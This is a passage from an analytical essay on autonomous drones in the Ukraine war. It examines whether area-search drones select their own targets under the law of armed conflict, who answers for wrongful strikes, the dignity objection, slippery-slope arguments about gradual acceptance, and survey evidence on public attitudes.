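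The comparison with artillery is weaker on time and place. A shell usually lands within a minute or two near a point the gunner chose, while a drone may strike an hour later anywhere in several square kilometres. The law also requires gunners to direct an attack at a specific military objective, so they may not shell a wood just because an enemy might walk into it. The comparison therefore helps a commander who knows the enemy is in the search box, but not one who only hopes a target will appear there.

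A minefield is a better comparison for a commander who is only hoping to find a target. The people who lay it choose the place and roughly what will set off the mines, but not the victim. This shows that people can choose an area and a trigger without choosing a target. The ICRC calls mines rudimentary autonomous weapons and points out that most states have banned anti-personnel mines. The comparison does not show that area search should be banned too, because a drone with good recognition software discriminates far better than a mine.

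A commander's responsibility for a strike does not prove that the commander selected the target, either. A commander can be fully responsible for a strike on a truck that only the software selected, just as the owner of a dangerous dog may have to answer for a bite without having chosen whom it bit.

### The case for no

People who draw a search box may not know what the drone will hit, or when, so they cannot judge whether that object is a lawful target.

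Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military. Sari argues that this duty applies to the actual person or object attacked, not to a class of targets. A commander may know that rocket launchers are military equipment, but the drone could still mistake a lorry for one.

International courts have also looked at particular targets. After Yugoslav forces shelled the Old Town of Dubrovnik in 1991, judges in the trial of their commander, Pavle Strugar, looked for credible intelligence of military targets there and found none. Asserting that enemy forces might have been inside was not enough. In a case about the siege of Sarajevo, appeal judges refused to use the character of the zones where attacks took place to decide whether the attacks were lawful. A commander who calls everything inside a search box "enemy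 territory" would face the same objection.

The ICRC and Sari disagree about when people must make these judgements. The ICRC wants them to assess every possible strike, across the whole area and period, before they activate the drone. Sari argues that nobody can finish verifying a target before it has been identified, so the duty continues after launch. If the drone has no link to its operator, only its software can do the remaining checks.

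The ICRC holds that people may use a search box only if they can judge in advance everything that could trigger a strike in it. Sari holds that part of the verification may happen on board the drone, which makes the quality of the recognition software a legal question as well as a technical one. The two views differ little when people have already checked every object that could match, but they differ greatly when unchecked vehicles can drive into the box.

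In most area searches, drawing a search box probably does not count as selecting the target. The people who draw the box do part of the selecting, but the drone makes the final choice of which object to attack. People have made that choice themselves only if they already know which objects the drone can find.

### Three search boxes

Suppose a scout drone is watching four enemy howitzers in a field. A strike drone's crew draws a 500-by-500-metre box around them, sets a ten-minute limit and loads "howitzer" as the target class. The software decides which howitzer to hit, but people have already found and judged all four. Under the chair's interpretation, and probably under the US directive, people have selected the target. This is less clear under the ICRC's definition, which has no explicit exception for groups.

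The answer changes if the information about the target is old. If the scout drone leaves and the strike drone arrives 40 minutes later, other guns of the same type may have replaced the ones the scout saw. The strike drone could then attack a gun that nobody had seen, possibly one belonging to the crew's own side.

The second box covers 10 kilometres of supply road for a whole day, and the software searches it for the class "truck". Suppose 30 military trucks and 300 civilian vehicles use the road, and the software detects 70 percent of the military trucks and mistakes 5 percent of the civilian vehicles for targets. On average, it would report 21 military trucks and 15 civilian vehicles, so about 42 percent of its reports would be false. If it searched for only ten minutes, about two civilian vehicles would pass on average, and it would make an average of 0.1 false reports.

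Nobody has selected any of these vehicles in advance. In a similar example from the ICRC, a commander activates a weapon against enemy troop carriers even though civilian vehicles could foreseeably trigger it. The ICRC considers this an indiscriminate attack.

No small drone can fly for a day, so the unit might send 24 drones for an hour each. People make 24 separate decisions only if they check new pictures of the road before every launch, which lets them stop when a column of refugees appears. Otherwise, they are repeating their first decision each time they load the same file.

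Suppose scouts then find a convoy of five fuel trucks, and the crew draws a small box around it that lasts a few minutes. This is much closer to the howitzer case. Closing the road to civilians or changing the target class to "tank" would also make a wrongful attack less likely, but the drone would still select the target.

For the third box, the commander has chosen a place and a time, but the drone is allowed to attack any person inside it. The ten quadcopters near Bakhmut reportedly worked roughly this way.

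If a scout has just seen six enemy soldiers in a trench inside the box, those soldiers could count as a specific group that people have selected. But any of them could surrender before the drone arrives, whereas a howitzer remains a military object even if its crew runs away. Selecting human targets correctly at launch is therefore not enough to make the strike lawful.

| | Known battery, ten minutes | Supply road, one day | Any person |
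|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the object | People, under the UN chair's interpretation | The drone | The drone, unless people have identified the group |
| What people do not know at launch | Which of the four guns it will hit | Which vehicle, where, when and whose | Who it will be, and whether they are still fighting |
| What would change the answer | The guns leave and others arrive | Scouts identify a convoy, or a person approves each target | Scouts identify a group of soldiers, though surrender remains a problem |
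| Main legal danger | Civilians close to the guns | Civilian vehicles | Civilians, medics, and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering |

### Applying the law of armed conflict

An attacker must distinguish civilians from soldiers, and civilian objects from military ones. In case of doubt, Additional Protocol I presumes that a person is a civilian and that an object normally used for civilian purposes is a civilian object. A howitzer is easy to identify as military, but a truck may not be. The ICRC warns that a weapon searching for utility trucks taken over by soldiers could easily attack similar trucks carrying civilians away from the fighting.

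Even a perfect picture may not show whether a person can lawfully be attacked. In an example from the ICRC, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base to help the enemy is taking part in the fighting and temporarily loses protection from attack. A civilian who steals them for personal gain stays protected, even though the theft would look the same on camera.

Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on a military target is still unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The commander therefore needs to know who will be near the target, which depends on where the drone finds it.

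Suppose an enemy truck could be in any of ten equally likely places. Nine are empty fields, and the tenth is beside a clinic, where a strike would probably kill five civilians. The average over all ten places is half a civilian death. A commander might accept that average to destroy an important truck, even though killing five civilians to destroy it would clearly be excessive.

The ICRC would not allow this averaging, because every possible strike has to be lawful. If nobody could tell where civilians would be, a commander could reasonably object that all attacks involve uncertainty and that only expected harm matters legally. But here the commander knows about the clinic and could leave it out of the box with little military disadvantage. The duty to take precautions would require this even if averaging were acceptable.

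Similar limits apply to adding up the military advantage of several strikes. The ICRC accepts that a commander may consider the strikes together when they form one concerted attack, for example on the radars of a single air-defence system. Sending five drones to search a road at the same time does not make five unrelated trucks a single target.

Precautions also include the choice of weapon. If a piloted fibre-optic drone could reach the same trucks, the commander might have to use it, because its pilot can see a bus and turn away. The ICRC argues that an army cannot skip a feasible precaution just because it has chosen an autonomous weapon. If the trucks are beyond the fibre-optic drone's range and the only other option is unguided artillery, a drone that searches an area might be the more careful choice.

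Attackers must also do everything feasible to cancel an attack when they learn that it would be unlawful. A crew with no link to its drone could watch through another drone's camera as refugees enter the box and be unable to stop the attack. The ICRC therefore wants autonomous weapons to let people intervene in time, or else to destroy or disable themselves. A short time limit reduces this danger, but a drone can reach a bus in much less than ten minutes.

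It is illegal to attack soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. According to the ICRC, states have not agreed on a single way to surrender, or even on what a white flag means. Software might also confuse a soldier putting down a rifle with one about to fire it.

A drone searching an area can select a man after he has raised his hands, which makes him the target. Defenders of area search can point out that an artillery shell cannot accept a surrender either, but a shell that kills a surrendering man usually does so because he was close to something the gunners were attacking.

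The protocol protects a soldier whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise, as out of the fight. If a commander knowingly chose a weapon that could not recognise surrender, it is a poor defence to say that nobody recognised the surrender because no person was watching. The ICRC adds that using many such drones together could amount to denying quarter, which means fighting so that there will be no survivors.

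### Separate targets in one village

Additional Protocol I also prohibits bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town, village or similar place as a single one. For example, a commander may not flatten a whole village because three ammunition trucks are in different streets.

Suppose the commander instead draws one 2-by-2-kilometre box over the village and sends three drones to search it for trucks. A defender of the plan could argue that this is not bombardment, because the drones do not destroy the houses between the trucks. A critic could reply that the commander has still made one judgement about the whole village, when each street needed a separate judgement.

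The defender is probably right about the wording, at least for three small drones, but the rules on landmines support the critic. In 1996, states applied the same prohibition to mines, even though mines also do not destroy everything between two targets. They evidently thought it was dangerous to treat a populated area as one target even when the explosions are small and far apart.

The commander can avoid most of the problem by drawing three boxes of 200 by 200 metres, one around each truck. Together they cover 0.12 square kilometres, or 3 percent of the original box. People can then assess the civilians near each truck separately. This is impossible if nobody knows where the trucks are, and a commander who uses the large box then relies on the software to find targets in a place full of civilians.

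### Who answers for a wrong strike

The state is the easiest to hold responsible. Under Additional Protocol I, a warring party is responsible for everything its armed forces do and may have to pay compensation for violations. It cannot avoid responsibility by arguing that the software chose the target. The December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems also states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines".

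It is harder to decide which person is to blame. Suppose a drone hits a civilian bus inside its search box:

- If the commander knew that buses used the road every hour and launched anyway, the commander may be guilty of a war crime.
- If an officer reused yesterday's box without checking for civilians, that officer was at least careless. This may justify punishment within the army, but war crimes usually require more than carelessness.
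- If a test report put the error rate at 1 percent when it was really 20 percent, the commander may have acted reasonably. The fault lies with whoever wrote the report, or with officials who approved the software without checking it.
- If everyone acted reasonably and the software made a rare mistake, there may be nobody to punish.

Critics call the last case a responsibility gap. Similar gaps exist with ordinary weapons, since a bomb with a faulty fin can kill civilians without anyone having committed a crime. A single software error may be just as accidental.

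The comparison becomes less convincing when an army uses the same software thousands of times. If officials know that the software mistakes 5 percent of civilian vehicles for targets and still approve it for busy roads, they know it will probably hit some civilians, even if no commander knows which ones. More of the responsibility then belongs to the people who approved the target class and the recognition threshold than to the crew that launched the drone.

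Outsiders can establish this only if the army keeps records. The United Nations draft calls for investigations and for operators who understand the weapon's limits. Investigators would also need the test results and the pictures that people saw before launch. Without them, nobody can check who is right if a commander blames the software and its developers blame the commander.

### The dignity objection

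Some people would object to a drone that selects human targets even if it never made a mistake. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations' special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised this concern in 2013. They argue that killing is so serious that a person should at least consider the human being who is about to die, and that using a machine to match a body to a profile treats that human being as an object to sort.

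Artillery is a problem for this objection because gunners rarely see the people they kill and do not consider them one by one. If a shell can kill a soldier without violating his dignity, it is not clear why a drone that detects him first would violate it. A supporter of the objection could reply that gunners do not delegate the judgement about an individual, because nobody makes one. On this view, the drone does select an individual, but it cannot understand what his death means.

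That is a real difference, but it is hard to show that it makes the death worse. The soldier might reasonably prefer to face a machine that checks for surrender rather than a shell, which checks nothing. Civilians might care more about surviving than about who made the decision. If area search killed half as many of them as piloted attacks, a ban based on dignity would lead to more civilian deaths.

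The objection is stronger when software replaces a pilot than when it replaces artillery. A pilot who watches a frightened soldier through a camera can decide to spare him, even if the law would allow the attack. A tired or angry pilot may show no mercy, but if software attacks without a link to an operator, no person can choose to spare the soldier.

The objection has little force for the howitzers because the drone is looking for equipment, although the attack may kill the crew. It applies most directly to a search box in which the drone may attack any person. The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people, mainly because they endanger civilians and soldiers who can no longer fight. Better software might one day weaken that argument, but people who believe that only a person should decide to kill another would still object.

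## Does each step make the next easier to accept?

Someone who believes that only a person should decide to kill may see nothing wrong with terminal homing, because a pilot has picked the target. Many critics worry about it anyway, since they expect it to lead to area search. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Each step leaves only a little more to the drone than the step before.
2. People judge each step against the one before it, not against full piloting.
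3. People usually accept a step that looks small by that comparison.
4. Armies can therefore reach, by degrees, a practice that they would have refused if someone had proposed it at the start.

No single step from terminal homing to area search looks very large when the arrangements this war has produced in between are included. The first premise looks doubtful when the two are compared directly, because a person selects the target in terminal homing and the drone selects it in area search. In the intermediate cases, software finds a truck again after it has passed under trees, or proposes one target for the operator to confirm. In Zaporizhzhia, according to Ukrainian officials, people chose a petrol station and software picked an object there.

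Even if all the premises are true, gradual acceptance is not always bad, because people sometimes refuse things at first out of misunderstanding. If area search turned out to kill fewer civilians than tired pilots do, people who gradually accepted it would be correcting a mistake. The argument counts against terminal homing only if people were right to refuse area search initially.

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh explains how such a sequence could work. He defines a slippery slope as any case in which decision A, which a person may like, materially raises the chance that others will later take decision B, which that person opposes. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, by Rizzo and Whitman, likewise treats a slippery slope as a matter of likelihood, not strict logic.

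Volokh argues that the risk of a slippery slope depends on whether other people will draw a line between one step and the next. Critics of slippery-slope arguments often reply that a clear line exists, but he considers that the wrong test. The difference between a pilot who taps a truck on a screen and a drone that chooses one is clear, but the commanders and ministers who make the next decision may not think it important enough to stop there.

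### Cheaper next steps

Volokh's simplest mechanism works without changing anyone's mind. In his example, a city considers putting cameras on street lamps. Twenty percent of voters oppose any cameras, 20 percent want cameras without face recognition, and 60 percent want cameras with it. But 30 percent of the voters who like cameras think they cost too much.

If the city votes on the full system at the start, it gets 60 × 0.7 = 42 percent and fails. Plain cameras get 80 × 0.7 = 56 percent and pass. Once the cameras are up, adding face recognition costs little, so all 60 percent vote for it. The voters who wanted only plain cameras have helped bring about the full system, which they opposed.

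Terminal homing could play the same part as the plain cameras. It puts a camera, a computer and tracking software on the drone, and Ukrainian factories already fit these by the tens of thousands. Ukraine's defence ministry supplies companies with labelled pictures for target recognition. Volokh also argues that a government that has run a modest programme has less to learn before running a larger one. Crews who have flown hundreds of homing attacks know how the software fails, and their commanders may trust them with software that does more.

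The hardware in this war is good evidence for this mechanism, but the saving is only partial, because area search also needs a more expensive computer, spare range and recent information about civilians.

The researcher whom GZERO Media interviewed said Ukrainian forces have also refused to combine a target-recognition chip with one that flies the drone because of false alarms, even though combining them was already cheap. If drones with all the necessary parts keep flying for years but still need human approval, cost was probably not the main obstacle to removing that requirement.

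### Attitudes that follow practice

People also use existing rules as evidence of what is right. Someone who knows nothing about peyote may reasonably infer that it is dangerous because it is banned. Volokh expects this habit to matter most when people have no firm opinion, find the subject complicated and trust the institution that made the rule. All three conditions could easily hold for onboard targeting in Ukraine. Few citizens know how an object detector works, and many trust their army. If the army lets drones finish attacks alone after a person has chosen the target, citizens may conclude that drones can also be trusted to choose targets.

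Between November 2025 and August 2026, Ukrainian officials went from saying that every strike required a human decision to describing area search without mentioning human approval. This change would be expected if each step made the next easier to accept, but worsening jamming alone could also explain it.

Sources told Euromaidan Press in early 2026 that many Ukrainians, and even Russians, were wary of fully autonomous weapons, especially if these might hit their own side. Two years of terminal homing had evidently not removed the unease. A proper test would ask the same Ukrainians the same question every year. If their answers did not change as homing drones spread, that would suggest that accepting one step does little to make the next easier to accept.

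Volokh adds that people often ignore small changes because they have little time for politics, and that reporters lose interest by the sixth or seventh step in a series. News coverage of this subject only partly fits this pattern. Journalists stayed interested in possible first attacks by a "killer robot", announcing one after the United Nations report on Libya in 2021, another with the Saker Scout in 2023, and another with the ten quadcopters in 2026. Longer lock distances and new defaults for lost links received far less attention, although they also change how much the drone does without a person.

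### Blurred lines

*The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* cites the philosopher Douglas Walton, who described a sorites type of slippery slope. The name comes from an ancient puzzle about a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet someone who keeps removing grains will eventually have no heap.

Human approval could disappear in the same way. Suppose an operator has 30 seconds to check each target that the software proposes. Cutting this to 27 seconds makes little difference, and neither does cutting it to 24. After nine such cuts, the operator has three seconds and can still press the button, but hardly has time to notice that the target is an ambulance. Yet an objector would have struggled to say which cut to refuse.

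Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop is an illusion, because operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the software's speed and authority. He thinks even an operator who correctly disagrees with the software changes nothing. That goes too far, since an operator who rejects a bus that the software has marked as a target may save everyone in it. But Hoskins is right that an operator can keep the formal power to refuse while having less and less chance to use it.

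The Hornet is this war's best example of a drone that is hard to classify as either homing on a chosen target or searching for its own. Its operator chooses or confirms a truck while the link works, but according to at least one account, the drone chooses a target itself when the link fails. If that account is correct, jamming could change how often the official statement that a person approves targets is true, even if the drone and the statement stay the same. For example, it could be true of 95 percent of attacks in a month with little jamming and 60 percent in a month with a lot.

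Armies could show that people still choose the targets by publishing what each type of drone does when its link fails before anyone has picked one. They could also report the share of wrong targets, planted as tests, that operators reject in training. If that share stayed the same as approval became faster, the shorter time would matter less than critics fear.

### Political momentum

Lawmakers rarely know exactly how strong a political movement is, so they look at whether it won last time. In Volokh's account, a victory on A makes the winning side look stronger, and some lawmakers then give way on B to avoid a fight, even if they do not think B is a good idea.

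Some Ukrainian drone makers would gain from looser rules, and they also gain if lawmakers believe that resistance is hopeless. In October 2026 LB.ua interviewed Maksym Savanevskyi, communications director of The Fourth Law, under the headline "It is no longer possible to stop development". The headline may be right, but Savanevskyi's company sells the guidance software in question.

There is little evidence that momentum has affected any decision. Nobody has shown that a Ukrainian or Russian official conceded because drone makers had won an earlier argument, and much of the decision-making is secret. Russia blocked a mandate for a binding treaty at the United Nations in November 2026, but most states still wanted one. Their support would probably have fallen if they had seen the spread of homing drones as a sign that the campaign for a treaty was lost.

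### Success without a visible disaster

Volokh is mainly concerned with decisions on new proposals, whereas the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied people who kept making what seemed to them the same decision. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a booster rocket. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan argues that NASA's managers made a disastrous mistake after an "incremental descent into poor judgment", and were not guilty of misconduct.

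Engineers had known for years that the seals were being damaged. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they added a heat-resistant putty, and because the shuttle kept returning, NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. Each review used what the previous one had accepted as its standard, so the limit moved much further than anyone had decided to move it. Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* quotes Vaughan, who calls this the normalisation of deviance, as concluding that engineers and managers had come to "carry on as if nothing was wrong".

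Lock distances could grow in the same way. The range of the Underdog module rose from 400 to 2,000 metres in about a year and a half. If intermediate versions had reached 600, 900 and 1,350 metres (invented figures), each version would have reached about 50% farther than the last, which sounds like ordinary progress. But over the whole sequence, the time in which a pilot might be unable to stop an attack would have grown from 20 to 100 seconds.

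NASA could recover its boosters and examine the seals, but a drone that loses its link and hits the wrong truck sends back no picture. Suppose the software attacks the wrong object in 5 percent of missions, and the unit finds out about one mistake in five. Over 50 missions, the drones would make an average of two and a half mistakes. But the unit would learn of a mistake in only 1 percent of missions, so it would have a 60 percent chance of hearing about none in all 50 (0.99⁵⁰). A commander who had heard of no mistakes could sincerely decide that it was safe to loosen the limits.

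This danger has not been established as fact in either army. No public record shows a unit relaxing its limits after harmless mistakes, and Ukraine's rules are too unclear for outsiders to tell which practices break them. The refusal to combine the two chips is evidence against this mechanism, because Ukrainian forces treated false alarms as a reason to stop. Records of near misses and of changes to the recognition threshold would be a much better test. If units usually tightened the threshold after an error, Vaughan's account would not fit them.

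### Norms that weapons help to set

Governments' standards can also change before governments discuss them. In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, Bode and Huelss (2018) argue that the debate about law and ethics misses how these weapons may shape norms, the shared standards of appropriate behaviour. Their later book, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Norms*, finds such norms in the testing, development and use of weapons. Its main example is air defence, where systems with autonomous features have been in service for decades and have already influenced what counts as meaningful human control. According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, the book's central claim is that international law alone does not determine the norms on the use of force.

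An air defence operator may have only seconds to overrule the system. If governments call that human control, a drone maker can argue that an operator attacking trucks needs no more time. The comparison leaves out the civilians on the road, but it could persuade officials who are looking for a precedent.

Terminal homing is probably the clearest case of a changed norm in this war. Geneva Call's booklet for Ukrainian forces recommends that crews stay ready to suspend an attack, but a pilot who has lost the link to the drone cannot do so. Tens of thousands of drones use terminal homing, and hardly anyone regards it as a breach. This supports Bode and Huelss, but people's acceptance of homing on a chosen target does not show that they are about to accept area search.

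Their theory would be in doubt if a practice continued for decades without changing the standards. The Harpy has searched for radars since the 1980s, and most states still do not accept drones that search for people. A supporter could reasonably reply that radars are too different from people for the Harpy's use to change standards on targeting people. But that would also mean that accepting one kind of target does little to make another easier to accept.

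### Jamming, manpower and the enemy's moves

A rival explanation is that armies judge each step on its own merits. On this view, they let drones steer themselves because jammers cut the link to the operator, and they would let drones choose targets if that became worth the risk, even if they had never used terminal homing. According to Euromaidan Press, autonomy could also let one operator direct strikes on several targets at once and let crews launch from farther away, which would help protect them from Rubicon, a Russian unit that hunts drone operators.

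Technical difficulty also affects the timing. Euromaidan Press found that navigation, target recognition and targeting assistance were already available separately. A drone developer in Ukraine's National Guard with the call sign Walrus expected both armies to adopt more of this technology within 18 months, but said building the full control system would be the biggest challenge. If armies have held back from area search because it is hard to build, the delay is weak evidence of whether people find it acceptable.

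Both sides appear to have wanted whatever worked against jamming. The best evidence is that they turned to fully piloted fibre-optic drones, which involved less automation, when machine vision worked less well than they had hoped.

The enemy's choices add to the pressure. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that battlefield incentives will completely push aside human decisions about proportionality and civilians. According to Small Wars Journal, the first state to make fully autonomous strikes normal will reset expectations for everyone else, and even disputed reports can influence doctrine and purchases. If so, poorly supported claims matter too. For example, the Ukrainian general who made claims about the Shahed MS001 also complained that Ukraine was too slow. If those claims are wrong, Ukraine could end up trying to match an ability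 that Russia does not have.

Need and normalisation can also work together, if commanders want area search because of jamming and nobody objects because they are used to terminal homing. To separate the two, a researcher could compare units that face equal jamming. Suppose 50 percent of the units with two years of terminal homing ask for area search, but only 20 percent of the units without it. Earlier use would then seem to matter, although keen units may have volunteered for both. Experience with homing could also have made area search easier to adopt without changing moral attitudes.

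Volokh admits that it is generally very hard to tell whether one legal change caused the next. A ceasefire would offer a better test. If jamming and losses fell sharply but armies kept widening what their drones may attack, military need could no longer be the whole explanation. For now, military need explains when armies took each step, and especially when they reversed one, better than the idea that each step made the next easier to accept.

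### Steps that armies refused or reversed

Kokhanovskyy says that nobody more widely implemented the method used with the ten quadcopters near Bakhmut. This is fairly good evidence against the idea that each step leads easily to the next, since the unit had apparently already taken the most important step, although there may have been other tests.

Perennial Autonomy reportedly refuses to support fully autonomous target selection, although it already sells drones that recognise targets. If the slippery slope argument were right, we would expect the company to take that next step. This evidence deserves less weight, however, because the statement came from an unnamed source and the company could reverse its policy for a large customer.

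The Royal Air Force's Brimstone missile is a stronger example. It could already search for vehicles by itself, but this ability had not weakened the British rules in Afghanistan, which led to a version that let a person choose each target.

A weapon can also become unacceptable after wide use. Armies used poison gas on a huge scale in the First World War, and in 1925 states agreed to ban its use in war. Anti-personnel mines were ordinary military equipment for most of the twentieth century, but the 1997 Ottawa treaty banned them for its members, which now include most states.

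In 2025 Ukraine moved to suspend its obligations under the mine ban treaty, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all began to leave it. They gave up the whole ban in one decision, rather than through a series of small exceptions, mainly because of the threat from Russia. Governments can still abandon a rule that resists gradual erosion when they think that keeping it might lose them a war.

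### What survey experiments found

Campaigners for a ban often cite opinion polls, partly because of the Martens Clause, a provision in the law of war that refers to the "dictates of public conscience". In Duck of Minerva's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), the political scientist Charli Carpenter describes a 2013 survey in which a majority of Americans, and of military personnel, opposed fully autonomous weapons. People who were unsure also leaned towards caution.

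Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, calls that survey the starting point for his own. He added context to the question, and opposition weakened when people read that autonomous weapons would be more useful than the alternatives. The Colgate Maroon-News, in *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes him as saying that moral qualms also "go away" when people learn that adversaries are already developing and deploying the technology. Both results fit the rival explanation better than the slippery slope, because people responded to the weapons' usefulness and to what adversaries were doing.

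*Algorithmic Aversion* tested the effect of mistakes. In June 2022, 999 Americans read about an invented United Nations operation against insurgents who were training in a Nigerian village. A commander could send either a drone with a human pilot or one that chose its own target. The researchers randomly divided the participants into five groups and told four of the groups how likely each drone was to mistake civilians for insurgents.

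| What participants read about the risk to civilians | Share who preferred the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| The same for both drones | About 13% |
| Somewhat higher for the piloted drone | About 61% |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | About 66% |

The last three figures are estimates based on applying the study's published odds ratios, one after another, to the 7 percent. The difference between 61 and 66 percent was not statistically significant. The fifth group read that the risks were equal and that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths, but this did not significantly change its choice.

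A separate sample of 300 people read the version without risk figures and guessed the risks themselves. They put the risk of a mistake at about 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the piloted one. This difference probably explains part of the opposition, but not all of it, because people who thought the risks were equal still tended to prefer the piloted drone.

Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about mistakes had similar effects in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Support was higher in China than in the other three countries.

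*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the largest recent survey. In January 2026, 9,000 people in nine countries rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). A system that destroys enemy units without human intervention got the lowest average rating in every country, but that average fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, where it was 3.89. The question described a defence system, and people might have rated a drone sent to attack lower.

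People who thought AI good for society were much more likely to accept this system, even after Jungherr and colleagues controlled for their other views. People who opposed letting machines make life-and-death decisions on principle were less likely to accept it, but this effect was smaller. If thinking AI good for society does make people more accepting of such systems, good experiences with AI at work or at home could do more to lead people to accept area search than years of homing drone use.

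The difference between the 7 percent in 2022 and the higher ratings in 2026 does not show that opinion softened. People in the earlier study had to choose between two drones, while those in the later one rated how appropriate a single system was. Someone could rate an autonomous system at 5 and still prefer a piloted one.

None of these surveys covered Ukraine or Russia, and none tested the slippery slope directly. An experiment could ask one random group only about area search, and ask another about terminal homing, then machine suggestion, then area search. Greater support for area search in the second group would be evidence that small steps matter. The existing results suggest that they may not be necessary, because support rose from about 13 to 61 percent, without intermediate steps, when people read that the software made fewer mistakes than the pilot.

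### Where a line could hold

A firm line can make the steps before it easier to accept. Volokh points out that people who like one step may vote against it because they fear it will lead to another. Someone who accepts terminal homing but fears area search has less reason to oppose homing if a credible rule forbids drones from selecting their own targets. Volokh also suspects that replacing a simple principle with a complex rule makes later slippage easier, because people then leave the subject to experts. Both points are reasons to draw a line that an ordinary soldier or voter can understand.

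The simplest rule would be that a person must approve each target. It also matches public opinion fairly well, since the unease that Jungherr and colleagues found was mostly about lethal force without a human involved. The rule could weaken as operators get more proposed targets and less time to review them, though a minimum viewing time would help.

Lost links are a harder problem, because a drone without an approved target would have to break off whenever a jammer cut its link. An army under heavy jamming would lose strikes to this rule every day. It is more likely to keep the rule if fibre-optic cables or better radios make lost links less common. Hoskins told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible", and the withdrawals from the mine treaty suggest that he is largely right.

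An army would lose less under a ban on autonomous attacks on people, because its drones could still search for tanks after losing their links. The ban would have ruled out the reported test near Bakhmut. But it could be weakened by adding target classes. Russian soldiers often attack on motorcycles, and a drone that searches for motorcycles is in effect searching for their riders. The ICRC's proposed limit to objects that are military by nature would exclude motorcycles. It would also exclude most trucks, which armies would be reluctant to give up as targets because they carry enemy supplies.

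Interceptor drones, which attack only other drones, could have looser rules, since few people object to shooting down a Shahed. The distinction would be fairly clear, because a target is either in the air or on the ground. But companies could reuse much of the same software against vehicles, so permission for interceptors should not automatically cover other kinds of target.

How long a limit lasts also depends on why people support it. *Algorithmic Aversion* separates objections that depend on the current state of technology from those that do not. A ban based on the software's mistakes becomes harder to defend as the software improves, and makers will be eager to publish favourable error rates. Better software would not weaken a ban based on the belief that a person must decide, but the study found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity drives opposition. Still, about a third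 of participants chose the pilot even when the autonomous drone was much less likely to hit civilians.

A ban is also easier to obey if it comes before any army relies on the weapon, as the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons did. A ban on drones that search for people could still come that early, since the public evidence for such attacks consists of a few disputed cases. For drones that search for trucks, that stage may already have passed, if the Hornet really does choose its own target when its link fails.
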